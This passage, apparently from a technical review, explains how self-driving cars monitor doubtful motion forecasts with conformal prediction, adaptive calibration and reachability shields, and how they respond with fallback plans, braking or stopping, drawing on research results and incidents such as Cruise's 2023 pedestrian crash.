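
A planner needs a circle for each step of the horizon. If each of 20 circles has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 100%. The usual solution is to divide the total allowed risk equally among the steps. To keep the total risk within 5% over 20 steps, each circle can have at most a 0.25% chance of failing.

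That requires many more cases. The rank p must not exceed the number of past errors, so (k + 1) × 0.0025 must be at least 1, which gives k = 399. The minimum rises with the number of steps:

| Steps covered | Permitted risk per step | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 399 |
| 30 | 0.17% | 599 |
| 80, as on the Waymo benchmark | 0.06% | 1,599 |

At the minimum, the radius is the largest error in the set, so one strange drive can determine how much space the car keeps. Splitting the risk this way is also wasteful. A forecast that is badly wrong after 3 seconds was probably wrong after 2.9 seconds too, but the calculation adds the two risks as if both errors never occurred in the same drive. The 2026 clearance method described earlier avoids the split by recording only the worst error of each drive.

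### A planner that stays outside the circles

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built these circles into a planner. At each future step, its path must satisfy

distance to the forecast position ≥ safety distance + C.

For example, if the safety distance is 0.5 metres and C is 1.2 metres, the car must stay at least 1.7 metres from the pedestrian's forecast position. If the pedestrian is within 1.2 metres of that position, the car is still at least 0.5 metres away from them.

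The planner can follow one plan to the end or replan at every step. When it replans, the car carries out only the first step of each plan, so the proof relies only on the circles one step ahead, although the later circles still affect the path. The proof also assumes that the planner finds a permitted path every time.

In the first test, a simulated robot moved around three pedestrians for 20 steps of an eighth of a second. With 2,000 calibration cases and a total permitted risk of 5%, each circle's radius was the fifth-largest error. The circles contained the pedestrians throughout in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%, well above the required 95%. Much of that surplus probably came from splitting the risk, and it made the robot leave more space than necessary. Replanning reduced the average planning cost from 414 to 367.

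The second test used a self-driving car and four pedestrians at a junction in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs, where the target allowed five. Lindemann and colleagues consider this a confirmation of their theorem, but the software differed from the theorem in three ways:

- Each run lasted 60 steps, but they had too little calibration data and calculated the radii for 30. By the same addition of risks, the limit for a whole run would be 10%.
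- For each distance into the future, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run.
- They let the planner break the distance rule at a cost, so that it would always find a path.

The result is encouraging for this junction, but the proof doesn't explain it.

### Adjusting the radius during a drive

A fixed radius is too small if the predictor gets worse after calibration. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, therefore adjust it during the drive, with a rule that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021:

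δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ (δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target failure rate, δ_t is the rate used to choose the current radius, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The value of e_t is 1 if the last error was larger than the radius (a miss) and 0 if it was not. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δ_t by 0.0095, and each success raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 successes to undo one miss. Here is how the radius grows after a run of misses with 99 past errors, if the list of errors stays the same:

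| Misses in a row | δ_t | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 95th smallest error |
| 1 | 0.0405 | 96th smallest |
| 2 | 0.0310 | 97th smallest |
| 3 | 0.0215 | 98th smallest |
| 4 | 0.0120 | Largest error |
| 5 | 0.0025 | No past error is large enough |

In theory the radius then becomes infinite, but Dixit and colleagues cap it at the greatest distance the other object could physically move from its forecast position.

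Like the CUSUM monitors, this method has to wait for the outcome. The radius for three-second forecasts depends on forecasts made at least three seconds ago. Dixit and colleagues' theorem covers only errors one step ahead, and it limits an average:

average coverage over T steps ≥ 1 − δ − (δ₀ + γ) / (T γ)

where δ₀ is the starting value of δ_t. With the numbers above and ten steps a second, the theorem guarantees 94% coverage over a minute but only 35% over a second.

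Their main test simulated a drone dodging a frisbee, 1,000 times for each setting. They ran ten values of γ in parallel and gave more weight to those that had worked best. The alternative in this table is a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, which treated the uncertainty as Gaussian:

| Method | Permitted failure rate | Runs in which the planner found a path | Frisbee avoided in those runs |
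|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 2.5% | 83.8% | 99.2% |
| Kalman filter | 2.5% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Adaptive conformal | 5% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Kalman filter | 5% | 97.6% | 100% |

With the adaptive method, the drone passed the frisbee at 55% to 64% of its average distance with the Kalman filter, so it wasted less space. But in nearly one run in five, the planner had no permitted path at some point, and the theorem doesn't cover those runs. Dixit and colleagues attribute the missing paths to sudden changes in the radius when γ is too large. The radius also came from the last 30 measurements, so at these failure rates it was about the largest recent error, which can jump when a single measurement enters or leaves the list.

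*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same kind of region in a planner that allows for uncertainty about the present as well as the future. The regions act as shields, restricting which actions the planner may choose.

### Adjusting caution by its results

All the methods above react to any bad forecast, including one about a road user who has no effect on the car. Nakamura and colleagues make this criticism of both Bayesian filtering and conformal prediction, because each judges the predictor in isolation. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, respond to the same problem by adjusting the planner directly:

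λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η (ε − ℓ_t)

Here λ sets how boldly the car drives, η sets how quickly λ is adjusted, ε is the acceptable average loss, and ℓ_t is the loss from the last decision, between 0 and 1. The loss could be high when the car comes too close to someone. If a forecast about a distant pedestrian is wrong but the car keeps a safe distance from everyone, the loss is low and the car doesn't become more cautious.

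The guarantee is

average loss over t steps ≤ ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe) / η + K] / t.

It requires the car to be "eventually safe", meaning that if λ stays at or below some value λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be no more than ε, whatever other people do. With ε = 0.05, η = 0.1, K = 20 and a starting λ that is 0.5 above λ_safe, the limit on the average loss over all steps so far is 0.30 after 100 steps and 0.075 after 1,000. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds.

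Lekeufack and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot crossing a crowded square in one recording from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The acceptable average distance to the nearest person was 2 metres. They tried several adjustment speeds, and the table includes the slowest and fastest for their own method:

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
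| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.06 m |
| Adaptive conformal regions, fastest of three versions | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m | 4.77 m |
| Decision-based, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.30 m |
| Decision-based, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.60 m |
| Always most cautious | Never | No | 2.27 m | 6.29 m |

The decision-based planner was faster than the one with conformal regions, and it avoided collisions at three of its four adjustment speeds. But the guarantee was weak. In the same table, even the planner that ignored people kept an average distance of more than 4 metres, double the target, and still had a collision. When the loss is based on average distance, long periods far from anyone can offset a moment of contact. A carmaker would need a loss that rises steeply near a collision, and even then the guarantee would limit only the average loss.

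Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that chooses λ before the drive. It computes the loss each past case would have had under different values of λ, then picks the boldest value with an acceptable average loss. With 99 cases and ε = 0.05, that average must be no more than 0.040. This version needs a simulator or a dataset that can show the effects of decisions the car never made, and it assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable.

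*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the version that adjusts during operation to several agents, each relying on a predictor whose workings it cannot inspect. The method still requires the most cautious behaviour to be safe, which is hard to meet on a road because a stopped car may be hit from behind. In the Stanford test, the planner with conformal regions sometimes stopped the robot, and pedestrians then ran into it. The test probably exaggerates this danger, because the pedestrians' movements were recorded and they could not step aside.

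### Where the guarantees stop

A fixed conformal radius loses its guarantee when a drive no longer resembles the calibration drives, as can happen in snow or after a software update to the predictor. Lindemann and colleagues suggest larger regions that remain valid for any distribution close enough to the original. Someone must then decide, without data from the changed conditions, how much change to allow for.

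Even in familiar conditions, the guarantee holds only on average, so forecasts can still fail often at difficult junctions, just as they can when overall calibration is good. Engineers could calibrate forecasts for junctions separately, but each category would need its own data.

The car's behaviour can also make the calibration data out of date. Suppose engineers collect forecast errors with a car that passes pedestrians at 3 metres, and the new radius lets it pass at 1.5 metres. Pedestrians may now stop or step back, which they rarely did in the calibration data. If the engineers then enlarge the radius, the car passes further away, and people's behaviour changes again. Lindemann and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the car's actions don't affect how others move. They argue that this roughly holds for a car that drives conservatively, but a car merging into dense traffic depends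 on other drivers making room.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this circularity by updating the planner in rounds and using a form of conformal prediction designed to withstand changes in the data. This is a more realistic starting point than the earlier assumption, but the guarantee still depends on how strongly people can react to each update.

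The adaptive rules do not assume that the future will resemble the past, but they limit failures only over the long run. At ten checks a second, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 checks, so an average coverage of 95% allows 300 misses, and many of them could occur close together. A long easy stretch makes this worse, because the rule keeps raising δ_t and shrinking the radius. In the earlier example, 500 successes in a row would raise δ_t to 0.30. It would then take up to 32 consecutive misses, or 3.2 seconds, for δ_t to fall below zero and the radius to reach its maximum. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 44 metres in that time.

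### When the regions leave no path

Suppose a street has 6 metres of free width between parked cars, and the self-driving car is 1.8 metres wide. If the forecast places a pedestrian at one edge, the car has a path as long as the radius around that position is no more than 4.2 metres. With a pedestrian at each edge, the limit falls to 2.1 metres. A radius of 2.5 metres would then leave the car no path, even if both people are standing still and waiting for it to pass. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

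Circles make this worse because they extend equally in every direction. Forecasts for cars are often wrong about speed, which shifts the position along the lane. A circle large enough to cover that error also covers the next lane. The two cars side by side in the earlier example were 1.7 metres apart, so with any larger radius the ego vehicle could not drive there at all. Long, narrow regions would waste less space, but they would still have to cover a sudden lane change.

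The problem is worse at a junction if the predictor gives only one path. If it forecasts that a car will go straight but three in ten cars turn, a 95% circle has to include the turning cars and may cover most of the junction. Separate regions around several predicted paths would be smaller, if one of those paths is nearly right. But DONUT-NLL has a miss rate of 9%, so regions that covered 95% of road users would have to extend beyond the error that the Waymo benchmark counts as a miss.

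Replanning helps because the circles shrink as the forecast moment approaches. If the radius is 0.5 metres for one second ahead and 2.5 metres for five seconds ahead, the 6-metre street looks closed from a distance but open when the car arrives. In the CARLA test, a single plan for the whole drive was impossible, but a planner that looked five seconds ahead and replanned twice a second could proceed. However, looking less far ahead can lead the car into a place with no permitted way out.

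A planner can also treat a region as blocked only for as long as the road user might be there, so the car slows down and passes afterwards. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two planning frameworks that account for time and use conformal prediction. Waiting works if the pedestrians move on, but they may wait too if the car slows down.

If no permitted path remains, the planner can shrink the regions and lose the guarantee, accept a penalty for entering them (as in the CARLA test), or switch to a fallback plan. Dixit and colleagues suggest backup controllers for this case but did not include one in their frisbee simulations.

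## What the car can do after an alarm

A planner that receives a warning about a forecast can leave more room, slow down, follow a backup path, stop, or ask a person for help. The severe responses can themselves cause crashes, and most alarms in ordinary driving are probably false, so the planner has to match its response to the evidence and the time left to act.

### From wider margins to a full stop

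The responses need different information from the monitor:

| Response | What the planner needs to know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replan with wider margins | Which road user, and how far off the forecast may be | There may be no path left |
| Slow down | Only that something ahead is doubtful | Delay, and some risk from traffic behind |
| Switch to a backup path | Which forecasts to disregard | The path must already exist |
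| Stop in lane or at the roadside | How likely the alarm is to be true | The stop can cause a crash or block the road |
| Ask a remote operator | What to show the operator | An answer takes many seconds |

Few monitors supply all of this. The planning-cost detector of Farid and colleagues identifies the road user that caused the alarm and runs in less than 0.1 milliseconds, but it does not estimate the forecast error in metres. Learned error modules and conformal radii provide that estimate, so a planner can use their output directly as a margin. A CUSUM total shows how much evidence has built up about one road user, but not which way that road user is likely to go. If a monitor only scores how unfamiliar the whole scene is, the planner cannot tell which road user to avoid, and slowing down is the obvious mild response.

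Remote help comes last because it takes time. At 15 metres a second, a car covers 150 metres while an operator spends ten seconds looking at the scene, so it must already have slowed or stopped without the operator's help. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, criticise earlier designs for assuming that a hand-off to a person is always safe.

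### How much road a late alarm uses up

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v² / (2a). At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 6 m/s², which is hard braking, that is 225 / 12 = 18.75 metres. Every second of delay before the brakes come on adds another 15 metres. Suppose a van unexpectedly blocks the lane 30 metres ahead:

| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
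| 0 s | 19 m | Stops |
| 0.5 s | 26 m | Stops with almost 4 m to spare |
| 1 s | 34 m | Hits the van at 24 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 41 m | Hits the van at 42 km/h |
| 2 s | 49 m | Hits the van at full speed |

The delay includes the time the monitor and planner need and the time the brakes take to build up pressure. At the speed of the Tempe crash, the car would have travelled 17 metres during Uber's deliberate one-second pause before emergency braking.

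A planner that slows the car at an early, doubtful warning can wait longer for better evidence, because the car then needs much less distance to stop. At 10 m/s, the same brakes stop the car in 8.3 metres, and a one-second delay adds 10. The total of about 18 metres is little more than half the distance needed at 15 m/s, although the speed is only a third lower.

Monitors differ greatly in how much delay they add. Farid and colleagues' detector compares costs at each time step of the horizon, so it can raise an alarm as soon as one observed cost is too high. The change-detection monitors of Guo and Su usually need several seconds, which is too long for an emergency stop.

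### Planning for the worst of several forecasts

A planner can also become more cautious without an alarm. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, gave a planner the forecasts of several separately trained models and made it prepare for the worst one. The planner generates candidate paths and computes a cost for each, based on jerkiness, travel time and distance from the reference path. The cost is infinite if the path collides with a forecast vehicle. The rule is

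chosen path = the path k with the smallest value of (max over models i of C(k, i)).

Here is an invented example of a car waiting to turn left:

| Path | Cost, model 1 | Cost, model 2 | Cost, model 3 | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 2 | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A planner that used only model 1 would turn, but a planner that uses all three models waits because one of them forecasts a collision. The models mostly agree in familiar traffic, so the rule has little effect there.

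Zhou and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator by having the car turn left across traffic that ignored the lights. Some situations were common in the training data and others were rare.

| Number of models | Plans without a collision | Average planned speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.09% | 6.89 m/s |
| 2 | 99.23% | 6.66 m/s |
| 5 | 99.61% | 5.91 m/s |
| 10 | 99.65% | 5.63 m/s |

Adding a second model removed 60% of the collisions and reduced the car's speed by only 3%. Going from five models to ten slowed the car by another 5% and hardly improved safety. In the 10% of situations with the most training data, using ten models reduced the speed by less than 2%, so the car slowed down mainly in rarer situations. Even with ten models, the planner still ran ten times a second on a computer with one consumer graphics card.

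The test was easier than real driving because Zhou and colleagues recreated situations from the models' training data. In a truly new scene, all ten models may make the same mistake, and then nothing in their forecasts would make the planner more cautious. The rule can also be too cautious. If every candidate path collides with something in at least one forecast, every path has an infinite worst-case cost, so the planner cannot choose between them and needs a fallback.

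### Keeping a backup plan at every step

If a car starts looking for a fallback only after the alarm, there may not be one. Sinha and colleagues therefore designed a controller that takes a step only when it has a fallback ready. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short plan, carries out the first step and plans again. They built it for failures of camera-based perception, not of forecasts.

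At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan together, under these conditions:

- The fallback plan stays within the safety limits for every disturbance and every estimation error up to a chosen bound.
- It ends in a "recovery set" within a fixed number of steps.
- Both plans begin with the same action.

Because the plans share their first action, the robot can take that action and still use the fallback. If the alarm goes off at the next step, the rest of the stored fallback plan is still valid, so the robot follows it instead of computing a new plan with bad data.

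A recovery set is a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without the failed component. Let y be the measurements that still work, such as speed, and π the rule the robot follows after the failure. The set X_R qualifies if

f(x, π(y), w) is in X_R for every state x in X_R and every allowed disturbance w,

where f gives the next state. A drone that has landed in a field is a simple case, because it stays safe by doing nothing.

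Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot never breaks its safety limits if a valid pair of plans exists at the start and the estimation error stays within the bound until the alarm. The proof also assumes that disturbances have known limits, that the remaining measurements are accurate and that the designers have found a recovery set. The engineers choose the error bound, and a wider bound makes normal operation more cautious but triggers the fallback less often.

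The monitor must therefore raise its alarm no later than the first fault, which is the first error outside the bound. To set the threshold, Sinha and colleagues use conformal calibration, the ranking method described earlier. They record the monitor's score only at the first fault of each calibration run, so it doesn't matter that scores within a run resemble each other. Their result for a complete run is

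Pr(no safety limit broken) ≥ 1 − δ − 1 / (n + 1) − TV.

Here δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of calibration runs that had a fault, and TV (total variation distance) measures how much the distribution of scores and errors at the first fault differs between calibration and use. TV is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap.

For example, with 79 faults and δ = 5%, the alarm goes off when the score exceeds at least four of the 79 recorded scores. By the usual ranking argument, the alarm misses a new fault of the same kind four times in 80, or 5%. The formula allows for 6.25% because it also covers cases that involve rounding. If conditions change and TV is 0.2, the guaranteed detection rate falls from about 94% to 74%.

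The lowest risk engineers can promise depends on how many faults they have collected. For a total risk of 5%, they need more than 19 faults. Otherwise, the only valid monitor is one that always raises the alarm. For 0.1%, they need more than 999. Runs without a fault do not count, so a carmaker would have to collect many failures before it could promise a low risk per drive.

### Tests with a drone and an aircraft

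In one of Sinha and colleagues' simulations, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. Its fallback was to land on either side. The drone slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a plan that would let it land on the far side. With a simpler controller, the drone started across without such a plan, and when its vision failed over the road, it landed on the road. A car faces the same choice before it enters a junction or a level crossing.

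The larger test used a simulated aircraft that steered down a runway by camera. Sinha and colleagues trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. After an alarm, the aircraft's fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the theoretical limit at every setting, and the false-positive rate was close to zero even with a permitted risk of 5%.

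With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which it stopped, it would have left the runway if it had carried on. The other stops were unnecessary. In most of them, the vision network had made an error outside the bound, so the alarm was not false in the statistical sense, but the error would not have caused an accident.

### What would change for forecasts

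A carmaker could replace the bound on perception errors with a bound on forecast errors, but some of the assumptions would then be harder to meet.

The alarm has to come no later than the first fault, but a monitor that compares forecasts with what happened can only react afterwards. Engineers could compensate by calibrating the monitor to a smaller error than the fallback can tolerate. For example, if the fallback is safe for errors up to 2 metres, the monitor could treat an error of 1 metre as the fault. The extra metre would have to cover any growth in the error before the monitor detects it, and this margin makes normal driving more cautious.

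The fallback must also work without the suspect forecast. Guo and Su point out that a bad forecast can leave an MPC planner with no valid solution. A fallback could instead use the other car's measured position and the physical limits on its movement, provided perception still works.

A recovery set for a car is hard to find. An aircraft stopped on an empty runway stays safe, but a car stopped in a traffic lane depends on other drivers to avoid it. The controller also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm. That may be acceptable for a landed drone, but it would make a robotaxi with frequent false alarms useless.

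Guo and Su describe their monitor as a trigger for a fallback but leave connecting it to the planner for future work. Their reported delays therefore do not show how many collisions the monitor and fallback together would prevent. Measuring that would require closed-loop runs in which the alarm changes what the car does, as in the aircraft simulation.

### Steering clear of states with no escape

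Reachability-based shielding keeps the car out of any situation in which a hostile driver could force a collision no matter what the car did. It does not need a forecast or an alarm. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues built such a shield into a full-size car (*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, 2020).

To guard against hostile drivers, Leung and colleagues work backwards from collisions to find the relative positions and speeds from which another driver could cause a crash even if the self-driving car evades as well as possible. A simpler method is to compute every place the other car could reach in the next few seconds and stay out of it, but that area quickly grows to cover the whole road. Leung and colleagues' set is smaller because their calculation assumes that the self-driving car will keep reacting as it sees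 where the other car is going, which the simpler method ignores.

The result is a value V for each situation, which estimates the gap in metres that would be left if the other driver did everything possible to cause a crash and the self-driving car did everything possible to avoid one. If V is zero or less, a crash may be unavoidable. The calculation covers seven quantities, such as relative position and the speeds of both cars, on a grid of about ten million points. Computing the values took around 70 hours, but the car only looks them up while driving.

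As long as V is above a small buffer of 0.05, the car follows its planner. Once V falls to the buffer, the steering and braking software may choose only actions u that satisfy

min over h of ∇V · f(x, u, h) ≥ 0,

where h is the other driver's action and f is the rate at which the situation x changes. In other words, V must not fall even if the other driver does the worst possible thing. Among the permitted actions, the software picks the one that stays closest to the original plan. Earlier shields switched completely to the strongest evasive action.

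Leung and colleagues tested the shield on a track, where the car had to swap lanes with a virtual car that a person controlled with a joystick. They compared it with software that only followed the plan and with the older, switching kind of shield. The new shield was almost as safe as the switching one and drove almost as smoothly as the unprotected software. The switching shield braked heavily and swerved far out of the lane.

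In a separate simulation, one version of the software forecast that the other car would keep its speed and heading. When that car curved into the self-driving car's lane, the two collided. The version with the shield avoided the collision without needing to detect that the forecast was wrong.

### Too cautious and not cautious enough

The drawback is that the shield reacts to very unlikely dangers. In one simulation, the self-driving car swerved off its path although the other car had stayed in its lane, because the two were side by side at similar speeds and a hostile driver could have turned into it. Leung and colleagues also assumed that the other car could change direction instantly, which enlarges the area to avoid. Farid and colleagues criticise the hostile-driver assumption for making the car react to unlikely dangers. Their comparison supports this criticism, since the reachability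 monitor ranked harmful failures less well than planning cost did.

Yet even with the shield, V dipped below zero in every case, although in theory it should stay positive. The calculation assumed that the car could turn its wheels instantly, but the steering needs about two seconds to move from one extreme to the other. In one run, V fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A buffer above 0.5 might have given the steering enough time, but then the car could not have swapped lanes even with a cooperative driver.

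The method also handles only two cars at a time. Adding more road users makes the calculation far larger, and in dense traffic there may be no state that is safe against all of them. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using V as a cost function in such cases, so that the car prefers a slow or glancing collision to a severe one.

A monitor could make shielding more practical by letting the planner use its forecasts for most drivers and apply the hostile-driver assumption only to the one whose forecast had failed. The car would then not swerve away from every car in the next lane, but it would have to detect the failure before responding, a delay that a permanent shield avoids.

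### The cost of braking for nothing

Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, M the harm that a response prevents when it is, and F the harm it does when the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If p is 1%, roughly the share of true alarms estimated earlier for rare failures, M must be more than 99 times F. Easing off the accelerator should easily meet this condition, but hard braking may not, because of the traffic behind.

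Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind at the same 15 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 6 m/s². If the self-driving car also brakes at 6 m/s², the follower hits it at a relative speed of about 32 km/h. If the self-driving car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the gap never falls below 8 metres, but the car takes 37.5 metres to stop instead of 19, which may be too far if the alarm is correct. A planner that also monitors the road behind can choose better between hard and gentle braking.

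In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars, after reports of three crashes in which other vehicles had hit them from behind. In the Cruise left-turn crash, the car braked hard for a turn that the other car never made, while in the Tempe crash the braking came too late. Both kinds of mistake have injured people, so a fixed rule to brake or to carry on after an alarm would be unsafe.

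### What the rules ask for

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver remains available. When such a system reaches its limits, it must issue a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must start a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It then slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². A car travelling at 15 m/s would cover 178 metres if it waited ten seconds and then braked at that rate. This procedure suits limits that the car can detect well in advance, such as the end of a motorway. For an imminent collision, the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre instead.

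The regulation does not set a detection rate for wrong forecasts, so each carmaker has to decide when a doubtful forecast justifies stopping. Driverless cars need different rules because they have no driver to take over. The UN forum for vehicle regulations had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would cover them.

### When the fallback does the harm

Pulling over can be dangerous because it requires the car to move when it may be wrong about what is around it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

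Cruise blamed the collision-detection software in its recall report, so a forecast monitor would not have prevented this. But the fallback made the injury worse because it relied on the same mistaken assessment of the crash. The car had already reached a fairly safe state, then left it without good evidence that the way was clear. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after such a crash.

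Once a car has stopped after an impact, the ten seconds a remote operator needs are no longer too long, so a person could check the cameras before the car moves again. But staying still is also dangerous on a fast road or a railway crossing. The simulated drone avoided that problem by waiting to cross until it knew where it could land, and a car can likewise wait until there is room for it on the far side.

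## Systems that predict and plan in one network

The fallbacks described so far assume a planner that receives forecasts from a separate predictor and can disregard a doubtful one. In an end-to-end driving system, one neural network turns sensor data into a path for the ego vehicle. Some of these networks also output forecasts of other road users, while others output only the path. A path-only network can still be wrong about what a van is about to do, but the error is spread across its internal values, so a monitor has no forecast position to check.

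### Which checks still apply

Networks such as UniAD and VAD have modules for tracking, forecasting and planning, but the modules pass each other learned features instead of finished forecasts. The plan can therefore draw on information that the forecast does not show. A wrong forecast may have had no effect on the plan, and a correct one does not prove that the plan took it into account. This changes what the earlier checks can do:

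| Check | If the network outputs forecasts | If it outputs only a path |
|---|---|---|
| Compare forecasts with events | Works, but the plan may not have relied on the forecast | Impossible |
| Compare actual and predicted planning costs | Needs an added cost function, and the plan may not have relied on the forecasts | Impossible without a second predictor |
| Test whether the scene is unfamiliar | Works | Works |
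| Measure disagreement between several models | Works on forecasts and plans | Works on plans |
| Check the plan against tracked objects | Works if the car tracks objects | Works if the car tracks objects separately |

The planning-cost detector of Farid and colleagues is the hardest to apply to an end-to-end network, which may have neither a cost function nor separate forecasts. Engineers could add both, but the detector would then evaluate the added parts, and its alarms might not apply to the network's own decision. Probability regret is easier to apply because it needs no reward function.

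### What developers have adopted

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes an industry moving from separate modules towards larger combined systems and end-to-end models. Waymo has partly made this move. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo trains the whole model end to end, but the model still outputs objects and road features in explicit form, partly so that software can check them during the drive. The model also predicts what other road users will do, and a separate onboard layer then verifies each path.

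Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars. The layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo's descriptions of the layer include no figures for how many bad plans it stops. The layer may also not be fully independent, since the 2025 article lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same decoder that generates the paths. If a pedestrian were missing from that decoder's inputs, the check might miss the pedestrian too.

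Waymo also has a commercial interest in this argument. Waymo's head of onboard software warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

Nikkei Business's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026), a sponsored article, describes a different kind of check from Nvidia, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers. A conventional system and a reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. Nvidia's design is for carmakers to adopt, so the report does not show how many cars on the road have such a layer.

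Other companies' practices are harder to establish. Wayve, a London company, is offering carmakers its learned driving system, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026*, an essay and therefore weak evidence, describes version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving as end-to-end. Neither description shows whether the company has a separate safety check.

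Researchers are also adding such checks outside the network. *AutoAgent0* (2026) addresses the problem that an end-to-end planner's internal representation of the scene may omit an important road user. A verifier examines the planner's proposed paths, and the car follows a path only if it passes this check. Otherwise, a recovery planner takes over.

### Robust imitative planning

An early method for making such planners more cautious came from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. They trained an ensemble of networks on recorded expert driving. Given the scene x, each network k assigns a likelihood q_k to any path y, which estimates how likely an expert would be to drive it. Robust imitative planning then chooses

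path = the y with the largest value of (min over k of log q_k(y | x)).

In other words, it judges each path by the network that rates it lowest. A further term favours paths that end near the goal. Here is an invented example at a roundabout, for networks that have never seen one:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5 | −12 |
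| Around the island | −5 | −6 | −7 | −6 | −7 |

Network 1 alone and the networks' average would both send the car over the island, but the worst-case rule sends it around. Zhou and colleagues' planner, described earlier, also plans for the worst of several models, but its models forecast other road users. The models here rate the ego vehicle's own path, so the method needs no forecasts.

The variance of the ratings serves as a warning. It is about 25 for the path over the island and 0.7 for the path around it.

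Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator. They trained every planner in one town and tested it on kinds of road that the town did not have. The table gives the share of runs in which the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation:

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
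| One imitative network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest rating | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest rating | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The worst-case rule did better than a single network on all three kinds of road, but it still failed in 58% of the roundabout runs. It was not clearly better than averaging, which did better on hills. Choosing the lowest rating cannot make up for the gap if none of the networks has learned how to drive around an island.

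To test the warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crash scenes for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before impact, which is enough time to brake. The ensemble's variance was a useful signal, but the likelihood from a single network was not. However, the ensemble scores were close to chance on the Shifts dataset, as described earlier, and the three CARNOVEL tasks in the table involve unfamiliar roads rather than unfamiliar behaviour by other drivers.

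An adaptive version asks a human driver to take over when the variance passes a threshold, then learns from what the driver does. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that it can lose earlier skills as it learns. It also relies on a human driver, and a driverless car has no one on board to take over.

### Checking both the scene and the plan

Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *REDOUBT* (2025), combine two checks, because a planner can fail in familiar traffic and can be confident in a scene it has never learned. Their system treats only one of the four combinations as safe:

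| Scene | Plan | Treated as | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Certain | Safe | Driving straight through a junction |
| Familiar | Uncertain | Unsafe | A left turn in dense traffic that ended in a collision |
| Unfamiliar | Certain | Unsafe | An overconfident turn across traffic |
| Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Unsafe | Leaving the drivable area at a drop-off point |

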